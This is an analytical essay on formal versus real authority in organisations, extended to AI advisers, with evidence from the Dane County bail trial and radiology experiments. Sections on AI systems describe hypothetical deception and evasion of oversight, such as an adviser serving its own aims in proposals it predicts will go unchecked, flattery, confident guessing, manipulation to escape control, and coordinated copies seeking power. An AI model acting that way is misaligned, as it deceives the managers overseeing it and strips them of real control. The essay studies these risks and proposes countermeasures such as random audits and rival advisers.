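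Rules settled nearly everything else in these factories. They specified what each person had to do, and seniority governed promotion even for executives. A supervisor could do little to reward or punish anybody. But no rule could prevent a machine from breaking down, and only the maintenance workers could repair it.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book, Crozier argues that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and more power when little else is uncertain. The maintenance workers therefore owed much of their power to rules that left little else uncertain. In a looser organisation, a production worker would also have had to please the foreman who could promote him. Crozier warned that his evidence was specifically French, and it came from only two organisations, the monopoly and a clerical agency.

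The monopoly's lower supervisors had largely given up. They rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in their work, even the parts the maintenance workers didn't interfere with. A few fought back, and they were much more dissatisfied than the others. This fits Crozier's explanation, but the maintenance workers may not have been the main cause, since the rules alone would have left the supervisors with little to do.

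The ability to repair a machine is technical power, because the machine doesn't have to agree. It becomes social power when other people change what they do to keep the repairer willing to work. This requires the repairer to have some choice about whether, when or how quickly to do the repairs. Suppose only one engineer understands how a company's servers fit together, and she has been asking for a month of reliability work. Her manager may order that work mainly to keep her from leaving. The order still comes from the manager, so a record of who gave orders would not show her influence.

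Subordinates who know more than their superiors have a reason to keep what they know to themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may have information that would make it easier for his superior to investigate projects. He gains by sharing it only if β is greater than e. Here β is the average value to him of her favourite project, as a fraction of the value of his own, and e is the probability that he learns what the projects are worth. When e is 0.9, he gains only if her choice is worth, on average, more than 90% as much to him as his own. A subordinate who is good at finding things out therefore does better by withholding the information unless their interests are very close.

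### What limits an expert's power

In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic looked at a wider range of people near the bottom of organisations, including secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates. He traced their power to their access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the equipment and other means that work requires. A secretary who keeps her boss's diary, for instance, can affect who gets to see him. He thought their power also depended on their effort and interest, how long they had been in the organisation and how easily it could replace them.

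How easily an expert can be replaced limits what he can demand. If a maintenance worker refuses to repair a machine and an outside mechanic can reach the factory by evening, the factory loses only an afternoon's production. If finding and training a replacement takes a year, the worker can ask for much more. The tobacco monopoly's hard trade tests presumably made replacements slow to find.

Written procedures can also weaken experts. Crozier thought experts were powerful only as long as nobody could reduce their own work to rules. A good repair manual would have let other workers fix at least the simpler faults. But removing one uncertainty makes the rest more valuable to whoever controls them. Crozier described a vicious circle in which employees who resent an expert group's privileges press for more rules and central control, which then make the remaining experts even more independent.

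Rival experts help a manager if she can play them off against each other. This would have been difficult in the monopoly, because each group of workers put strong pressure on its members and punished those who didn't conform. Experts can also play their superiors off against each other. Aghion and Tirole mention that a subordinate who answers to several people with different aims may get his way by doing this.

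### A new title, and firms without titles

Jacob Kaplan-Moss had the opposite problem when he became a manager and found that giving orders made things worse. He had the title and thought he knew what his team was doing wrong, but he still depended on the team to do the work. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this kind of dependence, since a project goes ahead once an informed superior picks it. That may be why the model makes formal authority look stronger than Kaplan-Moss found it.

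Kaplan-Moss, in *The Three Kinds of Organizational Power*, guesses that a person's role accounts for about 20% of their power in an organisation and relationships for 70% to 80%. That leaves little or nothing for expertise, which he says has rarely been useful in his own jobs. One of his examples suggests that he underrates it. He usually gets his budgets approved in days, while his colleagues spend weeks or months on theirs. He puts this down to getting to know the finance staff, whom he often helps by writing spreadsheet macros and other small programs that save them a lot of time. He says he doesn't do this to get favours later, and he may well mean it, but part of what he calls relationship power still started as technical skill.

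He also thinks orders are more effective when a manager gives very few. If he is right, an observer who counts orders will miss most of a good manager's influence.

Some firms have tried to do without managers. Valve, an American video-game company, told new employees in a 2012 handbook that they had no boss and should choose their own projects. Jeri Ellsworth, an engineer who had lost her job there, said the following year that the company had a hidden layer of powerful managers. She had reason to be bitter, but Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein, who have written a book defending managers, also describe informal hierarchies at Valve and similar firms. Kaplan-Moss has new managers read *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, in which Jo Freeman argues that groups that claim to have no structure have informal hierarchies too.

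These cases suggest that abolishing titles leaves real authority in place and removes one check on it. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can overrule a subordinate whose proposal she dislikes, but in a firm without managers it may be unclear who has the right to say no. The cases don't show that real authority goes to the people who know the most, since friendship or long service could also confer it.

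### An AI system in the superior's place

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to the model. The AI investigates for the superior and, with probability E, finds her favourite project at no extra cost. She decides in advance whether the AI or a human worker will have the final say. One of the paper's examples is a lorry that can drive itself but still has a driver.

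If the AI has the final say, the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI fails to find an answer. His gain from becoming informed is (1 − E)b, as it was under a human superior. As the AI gets better, he makes less effort, and Athey and colleagues say he may be tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". If the worker keeps the final say, he makes more effort, but still less than he would without an AI to fall back on.

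A fairly good AI can therefore be worse for the superior than none. Under the simplest cost function that Athey and colleagues consider, a worker without an AI always becomes informed. If his choices are worth 90% as much to her as her own, she gets 90 out of a possible 100 without an AI. If she gives the final say to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time, the worker's chance of being informed falls to 40%. She then gets 60 from the AI's successes and 0.4 × 0.4 × 90 from the worker's choices when the AI fails, or about 74 in total. The AI has to succeed more than about 89% of the time for her to do better with it than without it.

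This example depends on the worker always becoming informed when he works alone. If he became informed only half the time, she would get 45 without the AI and 67 with it. The risk is greatest where the AI replaces the attention of someone who was doing the job well.

Athey and colleagues conclude from this that, if workers respond strongly enough, a company may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best one available. It may even want what they call an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations annoy the worker so that he makes the effort to find something better.

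### An AI system in the subordinate's place

In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI has the final say only if the superior grants it, and it always picks the project she would want, except in one extension that allows for bias. An AI adviser that makes proposals for her to approve is more like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, and it can have real authority without anyone having decided to grant it.

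Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, considered a person whose judgement gets worse as they have more situations to watch. Past a certain number, the machine effectively decides, which Gans called "real machine authority". In an article with the same title, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

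The same arithmetic of overload applies to AI systems. Suppose a manager has time to investigate 20 proposals a week. If she receives 100, E is 0.2, and an adviser with an e of 0.9 settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. If an AI system sends her 1,000 proposals of the same quality, more than a human subordinate could realistically write, E falls to 0.02 and the system settles 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%.

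The argument about effort doesn't apply to AI advisers. Athey and colleagues point out that effort is no significant burden to an AI once it is built, so close supervision shouldn't reduce its effort. Overloading a manager with human subordinates reduces her control but encourages them to show initiative, while overloading her with an AI's proposals only reduces her control. She has more reason to check advice from an AI than from an equally well-informed person, but she will probably have less time to do it.

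Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who has found nothing will admit it, because a blind choice could turn out badly for him too. AI models have no such stake in the outcome, and they sometimes give wrong answers with great confidence. If an adviser always proposes something and the superior can't tell when it is guessing, she approves a guess in the 8% of cases where nothing would otherwise have happened. Her approval then depends on how competent the adviser seems, and the adviser would have more real authority than an honest subordinate with the same knowledge.

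### Approval that means something

Recent work on people and AI systems makes a similar distinction between the right to decide and real influence, though mostly without measuring it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) discusses AutoResearchClaw, a system in which AI agents can move a research project from stage to stage by themselves, but a human researcher controls whether it continues at certain checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues note that whoever selects the hypotheses, evidence or options can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

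They argue that human approval is only a formality unless the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks and really refuse. They add that explanations or confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI systems perform together.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior can still use her veto if the subordinate can prove what he knows. She can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows her that it isn't harmful. This would work well if an AI system proposed a change to a company's software, since engineers can test the change before they use it. It would work badly if the AI proposed merging two departments, because nobody can run the merger twice, and the evidence would be mostly the AI's opinion.

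A superior might instead let the adviser start a project and keep the right to stop it. Aghion and Tirole point out that she will then step in only if the project's harm to her is greater than the cost of stopping it. If stopping it costs 30, she will tolerate a loss of 20. The harder an AI system's actions are to undo, the more of them she will let stand.

It is less clear how ideas about rank will affect people's willingness to follow an AI system. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that people judge an order by the relationship it occurs in. People accept a boss giving orders to an employee, for example, but not the reverse. Earp and colleagues ask whether such norms carry over to AI systems in similar roles. A manager might reject an AI assistant's instructions as out of place, or she might find its advice easier to take than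 that of an ambitious deputy, who would gain standing by being right.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviews 120 papers on people and AI at work and finds that only 14 deal directly with who has the authority to decide. It applies Aghion and Tirole's terms to AI, but associates an AI's superior information with formal authority and the worker's judgement of context with real authority. In the original model, superior information gives a subordinate real authority but no formal rights. Experiments on how often people follow AI advice provide firmer evidence about influence than any of these frameworks.

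### Judging the adviser's aims

The assumption about α, which measures how closely the subordinate's interests match the superior's, applies least well to AI systems. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, and the superior knows it when she decides whether to approve the subordinate's proposal. They mention that she might improve the match through recruitment, training, career paths and rules about what he may do. A large enough bonus can also give him reason to recommend the project she prefers. She will often have some idea of what a human subordinate wants, because she knows what he earns and which job he hopes to get next.

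An AI system has no salary or career to lose. Its aims, so far as it has any, come mostly from training by a company that she doesn't control. Earp and colleagues call relationships between people and AI systems "layered", because the provider behind the AI shapes what it does. How well the adviser's proposals match her interests may therefore depend partly on the provider's interests, and may change when the provider releases a new version.

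She can also judge an adviser by its record, but she can tell whether it proposed her favourite only when both of them were informed, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. After 100 decisions, she has about 18 comparisons. Even if the adviser proposed her favourite all 18 times, its true rate could be as low as about 85%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, she would have chosen differently in about 11 of the 72 decisions that the adviser settled.

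Even this assumes that the adviser makes the same kind of proposal whether or not his superior will check it. A subordinate who can predict which proposals she will investigate can serve her interests in those and his own in the rest, and so could an AI system with aims of its own. She can make this harder by waiting until the proposals are in and then choosing at random which ones to investigate.

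A second adviser would also help, if it is a real rival to the first. Another copy of the same AI model would probably share the first one's mistakes and aims, so she would learn little from their agreement. A model from a different company may share some of them too. But when two advisers disagree, at least one is not proposing her favourite option, and she should investigate those cases first.

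## Does greater intelligence bring power over people?

An adviser who knows more than his superior can determine most of her decisions, but only while she keeps asking for his proposals and approving them. Some people expect an AI system much more intelligent than people to gain power without anyone's approval. Others think intelligence has little to do with who holds power.

### Stalin and the physicists

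Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, defended the second view in May 2026. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. It would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

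On that definition, the claim that more intelligence brings more power is true by default, so it can't be used to predict what a more intelligent AI system could do. Patel then considers a narrower definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. On this definition the claim could be false, and he thinks it mostly is. Physicists don't run the world, and he suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height.

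Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes more from the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that AI systems could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

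Legitimacy explains a president's power in office better than it explains how he won the election. Any winner would have had the same formal authority, so a candidate's own abilities could matter a great deal in getting elected, even if the office supplies nearly all of his power afterwards. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they could not, which suggests that intelligence is one requirement, along with the others the reader listed: charisma, a desire for power and a tolerance for risk.

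### The scores of Swedish leaders

Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service, and researchers have matched their scores with the jobs they later held. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. When the men were 18, the military measured their height and tested their cognitive ability. Psychologists also interviewed each man to judge his noncognitive ability, which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

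The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, ranked above 83% of the men in cognitive ability, 92% in noncognitive ability and 74% in height. So Patel's guess about height seems wrong for this group, though he was thinking of people with far more power. Noncognitive ability had a weight of 58% in predicting who became a chief executive, compared with 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height.

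Men in the top 4% for cognitive ability made up 17% of large-company chief executives, about four times their share of the population. But more than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. Some were doctors or academics who may never have wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 worked in management, more than 100 times the number of large-company chief executives. Nearly all of these managers had to miss out because there were so few top jobs, but if the traits alone had determined who got those jobs, they would have gone to the few men at the very top of the ranking.

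Among the chief executives, the three traits explained only about 7% of the variation in firm size and 9% of the variation in pay. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits seem to be necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military records for men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. These are average scores for several occupations in 2011, on a scale from 1 to 9 where the average man scores about 5:

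| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Economists scored higher than members of parliament on the cognitive test but lower on leadership, which fits Patel's remark about physicists. But within politics, cognitive scores rose with rank, from 5.5 for council candidates who lost to 6.4 for members of parliament. Family privilege doesn't explain most of politicians' lead over the population, because their lead over their own brothers was 70% as large.

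These scores predict who gets a post, but not how much power he has in it. Adams and colleagues followed executives who moved between firms and found that their traits explained almost none of the differences in how they managed. The data also cover only men in one peaceful democracy.

### Beyond the human range

A difference in intelligence much larger than those among people could have a large effect on power, even if the correlation among people is weak. If traits explain 7% of the variation in firm size, the correlation is the square root of 0.07, or about 0.26. A chief executive who is one standard deviation above his peers in these traits therefore runs a firm that is, on average, 0.26 standard deviations larger. If the relationship stayed linear, someone five standard deviations above them would run a firm 1.3 standard deviations larger than average. That is larger than about 90% of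 firms, if sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hardly anyone is that far above their peers, so the data can't show whether the relationship stays linear.

If running speed explained 7% of the differences in how many parcels couriers deliver on foot, nobody could work out from this how many parcels a van would deliver. It might deliver ten times as many because it can carry more, or hardly any more if couriers spend most of the day waiting for people to answer the door.

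The Swedish data give some evidence against a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence within the human range. Adams and colleagues tested whether very high intelligence is a handicap for a chief executive by dividing the top scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each. A straight line still fitted the relation between ability and pay quite well. But pay is an imperfect measure of power, and the data cover only Swedish men, so it is unclear from them whether the relation holds beyond human intelligence.

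People who are good at one thing also tend to be good at others. Cognitive and leadership scores had a correlation of 0.34 in Dal Bó and colleagues' data, so a high cognitive score partly indicates social skill. An AI system trained on code may reason well without that social skill, in which case the Swedish figures would exaggerate how much its reasoning would help it to lead.

Every man in the data could be appointed to a post, sign a contract, join a political party and go to meetings. The scores can't show how much intelligence would help a candidate who can't legally be appointed.

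### Gorillas, dogs and social manipulation

In *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) argues that humans dominate other species because human brains have capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas, for example, now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, he argues, they too could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control.

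General intelligence may not be what put humans ahead. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one participant suggests that humans may instead have become better at storing and communicating information. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly say that the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes was that Newton lived later and had more existing work to build on.

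This is a good objection to Bostrom's account of human history, but it is less reassuring about AI. Developers train AI models on a vast amount of human writing, and copying a model, along with everything it has learned, takes only as long as copying a file. If humans came to dominate because they share knowledge well, AI systems could have the same advantage, only greater.

Bostrom also listed several "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. They include hacking, technology research, strategic planning and improving its own intelligence. Another is social manipulation. As *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, an AI system could use this power to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. Some of these powers could lead to others. A system good at AI research might build its own social skills, and one good at manipulation might get human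 researchers to improve it.

Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with social manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy, knows that superior intelligence soon stops helping. The dog is a poor example because a clever speaker's biggest advantage would be in language, and a dog can't follow an argument. The owner may also be able to get the bone by offering meat in exchange. Experiments in which AI systems try to persuade adults are much better evidence than either case.

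Social skill is partly a cognitive ability, and some of it looks trainable. Training works best when a system can make many attempts and quickly learn which ones succeeded. A developer can ask people's opinions before and after a ten-minute conversation, and repeat this with thousands of people, so persuasion in a single conversation may not be much harder to train than coding. Finding out whether a leader has earned the lasting trust of her staff takes far longer, and each attempt requires a real organisation. Patel's claim that training on code doesn't bring power may therefore be true of today's training methods but not of others that developers could use.

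### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman's main argument is about how far ahead a task requires planning. They call a task short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with software or a bridge design. A long-term task, such as increasing a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expected AI systems to overtake people in many kinds of short-term work, including software engineering, hacking and marketing, but to have a much smaller advantage in setting long-term strategy.

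Their main reason is that events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. A sophisticated weather model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until it does no better than the seasonal average. If companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, a brilliant strategist's ten-year plan may be little better than a competent one's.

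Long-term tasks are also harder to train for. Suppose a system makes a series of decisions and gets a reward only at the end, and each decision has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 20 decisions in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), but through 100 decisions in only 0.6%. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company can't go back in time to try a different decision.

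Barak and Edelman therefore imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI systems. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage, or that a board would trust an AI chief executive. The AI might recommend accepting a large loss for a later gain, as a chess player does when sacrificing a queen, and its only explanation might be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies that no director could check.

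Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish scores. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Even the heads of companies with 250 or more employees scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above average. But this shows only that companies don't choose leaders mainly for their cognitive ability, and more of it might still help. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if that improved results. This assumes boards can tell which chief executives do well because they are clever, but researchers with decades of data still disagree about how much chief executives affect their companies' results.

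Part of the argument is now out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks is a big advance on that, but still far short of ten years.

However, a leader may not need to see ten years ahead. Suppose a firm reacts to each week's events slightly better than a rival of the same size, and so grows 0.1% more every week. After ten years it will be 68% larger than the rival, though nobody planned more than a week ahead. Quick reactions may be more useful in an unpredictable world, where elaborate long-term plans are less useful.

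### A thousand Trevithicks

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, though having lots of people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. The second correlation may exist partly because richer countries can afford better schools and healthcare, which can raise IQ.

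Several readers replied that an AI model is more like a country than like one inventor. A developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of it, and the copies can share memories and exchange messages more easily than people can. One commenter argued that these nearly identical copies could pursue a goal together in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Human leaders need authority partly because their followers would rather do other things, so copies that shared a goal would need much less of it.

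This seems to be the best reply to Patel, because it follows from his own view about groups. But it depends on the copies having the same goal, and two copies working for rival companies will have opposite instructions. They would cooperate only if training had given them an aim that overrode those instructions. However many copies agree, they still need a minister's signature if the law requires it.

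Running as many copies could help AI systems gain power over people. One reader imagined an election in which only one candidate could speak to every voter individually. A human candidate working 12 hours a day would need 38 years to talk to a million voters for ten minutes each. Enough copies of an AI model could do it in an afternoon, though voters might not trust a candidate who was having so many other conversations.

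Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone. A reader objected that outcompeting and outthinking people are hard to tell apart, because Amazon outcompetes other shops by thinking very hard about its supply chain, its stock and where to buy land. The reader is right that success in business takes a lot of thought, but Patel's forecast still differs importantly, because a successful firm has what Wentworth calls bargaining power. It can hire people and give them orders under ordinary employment contracts, without their needing to believe that an AI system has any right to command them.

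The law would still give control of such a firm to its directors and owners. If they understood the business well enough to overrule the AI systems, they would keep most of the power. If they approved whatever the systems proposed, they would have only formal authority, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, and the systems would in effect make the decisions.

### What thinking faster can't speed up

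People who accept that AI systems will become far more intelligent than humans disagree about how much difference that would make. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He thinks more intelligence keeps helping up to an extremely high level in chess and Go, but that in fields such as biology, people have to try things out and then comply with the law, or change it, before a medicine reaches patients.

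Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, of which six go on thinking and four on trials and official approval. If an AI system thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces, the medicine takes

T = 4 + 6/s years

When s is 10, this comes to 4.6 years. When s is 1,000, it is four years and about two days, so even an infinitely fast thinker could save only about two more days.

Critics reply that a far more intelligent system might need fewer trials, which would shorten the four years as well. They also point out that people differ greatly in ability although every human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would be surprising if the useful limit of intelligence lay just above the cleverest human. These are reasonable points, but no amount of intelligence removes the need for observation. How a particular disease behaves, or what a particular minister wants or fears, can't be worked out from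 the laws of physics alone. An AI system would have to learn what the minister wants and fears in order to influence her, although one that already managed her email might know a good deal.

Some of the delay in the example comes from other people's right to say no. Amodei has suggested that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could go to Mars and build its own automated factories and society. The need for official approval slows an AI only if it has to wait for approval or people can make it wait.

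### When nobody has to obey

One of Patel's readers made the more radical objection that people need one another to achieve their goals because they have roughly similar intelligence, but a superintelligent system could create new instances of itself to do whatever it needed. Another reader thought the right comparison might be between humans and lions rather than between two politicians.

Bostrom's gorillas, for example, don't follow human orders and have no beliefs about whether humans have a right to rule. People still decide the gorillas' fate by cutting down forests or protecting them. In the terms used earlier, this is technical power, because it doesn't require the gorillas' compliance. So even if Patel is right that intelligence brings little authority, people could still lose control over their future to a more intelligent system.

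But an AI system would need far more than intelligence to do without people. It runs on chips and electricity, and people still do much of the work of building and repairing the factories and power stations that supply them. Until machines can do all of that work, some people will be like Crozier's maintenance workers, who had power because nobody else could mend the machines. They could refuse to help if they knew what they were helping with, but a technician who repairs a power station for a company doesn't usually ask who decided to hire him.

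On computer networks, by contrast, an intruder can copy files or move money without the owner's agreement. Barak and Edelman thought people might be able to defend themselves with their own AI tools, for example by producing much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. They preferred this to relying only on AI systems having the right goals, partly because secure software also keeps out human criminals.

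## How much do AI systems change the decisions people make?

AI systems still depend on people to sign contracts, hire staff and repair power stations, so for now much of their influence over institutions has to come from changing what people decide. Dahl measured power as the chance that someone does something when ordered to, minus the chance that they do it without the order. This measure works equally well for advice. Researchers can show people an AI system's advice in some cases, hide it in others and compare the decisions.

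### Acceptance and influence

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI system recommends which supplier a company should use, and the company's managers follow its recommendation in 95 of 100 cases. The system seems to be running the purchasing department. But in another 100 similar cases the managers can't see the recommendation, and in 90 of them they choose the supplier it would have named anyway. Dahl's formula gives

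M = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

so the system changes about five decisions in every hundred. The acceptance rate of 95% is misleading because it mostly measures how often the managers and the system agree.

When people would make the recommended choice 90% of the time anyway, M can't be higher than 0.10. It therefore helps to measure how often the system changes people's choices in the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently. Here the managers would have chosen differently in ten cases, and the system changed their choice in five, or half. A small M can also matter a lot if one system advises many people. In a firm that makes 100,000 such choices a year, an M of 0.05 means 5,000 changed choices.

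An effect this small is easy to miss. With 100 cases in each group, chance could move the result by seven percentage points either way, so a firm that measured a five-point effect couldn't rule out zero. With 1,000 cases in each group, that margin falls to about two points.

A system that tells people what they want to hear could have a higher acceptance rate and even less influence. If a manager asks whether it would be wise to drop a redesign and work on reliability, her wording may reveal which answer she hopes for. A system that always gives her that answer is like Dahl's chameleon, a senator who always sides with the expected majority. The manager follows its advice every time, but she would have done the same without it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) raises a similar worry about medical chatbots, which a patient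 may steer towards a diagnosis by saying which one he prefers.

An AI system that only agrees with a manager can still change what she does. Without its encouragement, she might have asked a colleague, who would have talked her out of the idea. The system then has some influence over whether she goes ahead, but none over which option she prefers. Researchers can separate influence from flattery by having people write down their choice before they see the advice, and hiding that choice from the system. They can also pick the recommendation at random.

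### Odd and even cases in Dane County

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in one of the clearest tests of how algorithmic advice affects real decisions. They decided whether newly arrested people should pay cash bail or go free on a "signature bond", which requires no payment. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment used a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date or commit a new crime. A further formula turned the scores into a recommendation. This kind of system is much older and simpler than a language model, and the judge's opinion couldn't affect the recommendation because it wasn't an input.

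According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court employees numbered the cases as they came in and gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Whether a case number is even has nothing to do with the person arrested, so the odd-numbered cases show what judges would have decided without the advice.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. They knew what the tool recommended in every case, even when the judge didn't. Their counts give these results, with the differences worked out before rounding:

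| | Without printout | With printout | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 |
| Matched, where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 8.3 |
| Matched, where the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.4 |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | 0.4 |

The tool's influence was about 0.056 by Dahl's measure, or 5.6 percentage points. The judge agreed with the tool in about three-quarters of the cases with the printout, but also in 70% of the cases without it, so the first figure alone would overstate the tool's influence. The printout brought the judge into agreement in a little under a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, after subtracting any cases where the judge moved the other way. The true effect could be from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

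Judges set cash bail about equally often in both groups (bottom row), because the printout made it more likely for some people and less likely for others. An observer who looked only at the overall rate could have missed the effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's advice didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate. Used alone, the tool would have done worse than the judges, partly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have committed no crime if released. A language model in the judge's place also did worse.

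*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results of the same trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds with the printout and 58% without it. But across the whole trial, the share who went on to new criminal activity was almost the same, at 28% with the printout and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

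Griffin and colleagues suggest that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail made little difference to what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. On their account, the tool had some power over the court but hardly any to reduce crime. A tool might do more good if it estimated the effect of a decision instead of how risky a person is. *Triage Score* (2026) proposes a counterfactual risk score, using a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah.

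The trial may understate the tool's influence on decisions, because a judge who learned from the printouts which facts raised the scores could have applied that lesson in the odd-numbered cases, which had no printouts. That would narrow the gap between the groups. The result also depends on which judges took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes when judges are more or less responsive to advice.

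### When doctors get a second opinion

The evidence from medicine is mixed on whether a language model sways people more than a printed score does. It might, because a model can explain its reasoning and answer questions.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Doctors with access to a language model got a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who used only conventional resources. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained only about an eighth of what they might have gained by copying its answers.

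However, this tested the effect of having an adviser available, and doctors may not have asked the model the right questions or believed its answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of the same model, GPT-4, found a modest improvement. It also notes that doctors may benefit more when they are trained to use such systems.

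Doctors followed the advice much more closely in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had made up the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

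| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These differences resemble the measure that Dahl wanted for senators, but he had to worry that a senator was merely predicting the result. Here the researchers fixed the supposed AI's suggestions in advance, so the suggestions could not have been copied from the radiologists. If the two sets of mammograms were about equally hard, the suggestions had a great deal of influence, even over experts.

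The suggestions probably had more influence than a real product's would have for long. Thirty per cent of the later ones were wrong, and a hospital that found this out would presumably stop using the system. Every mammogram also came with a suggested answer, whereas the doctors in the 2024 trial had to consult the model themselves.

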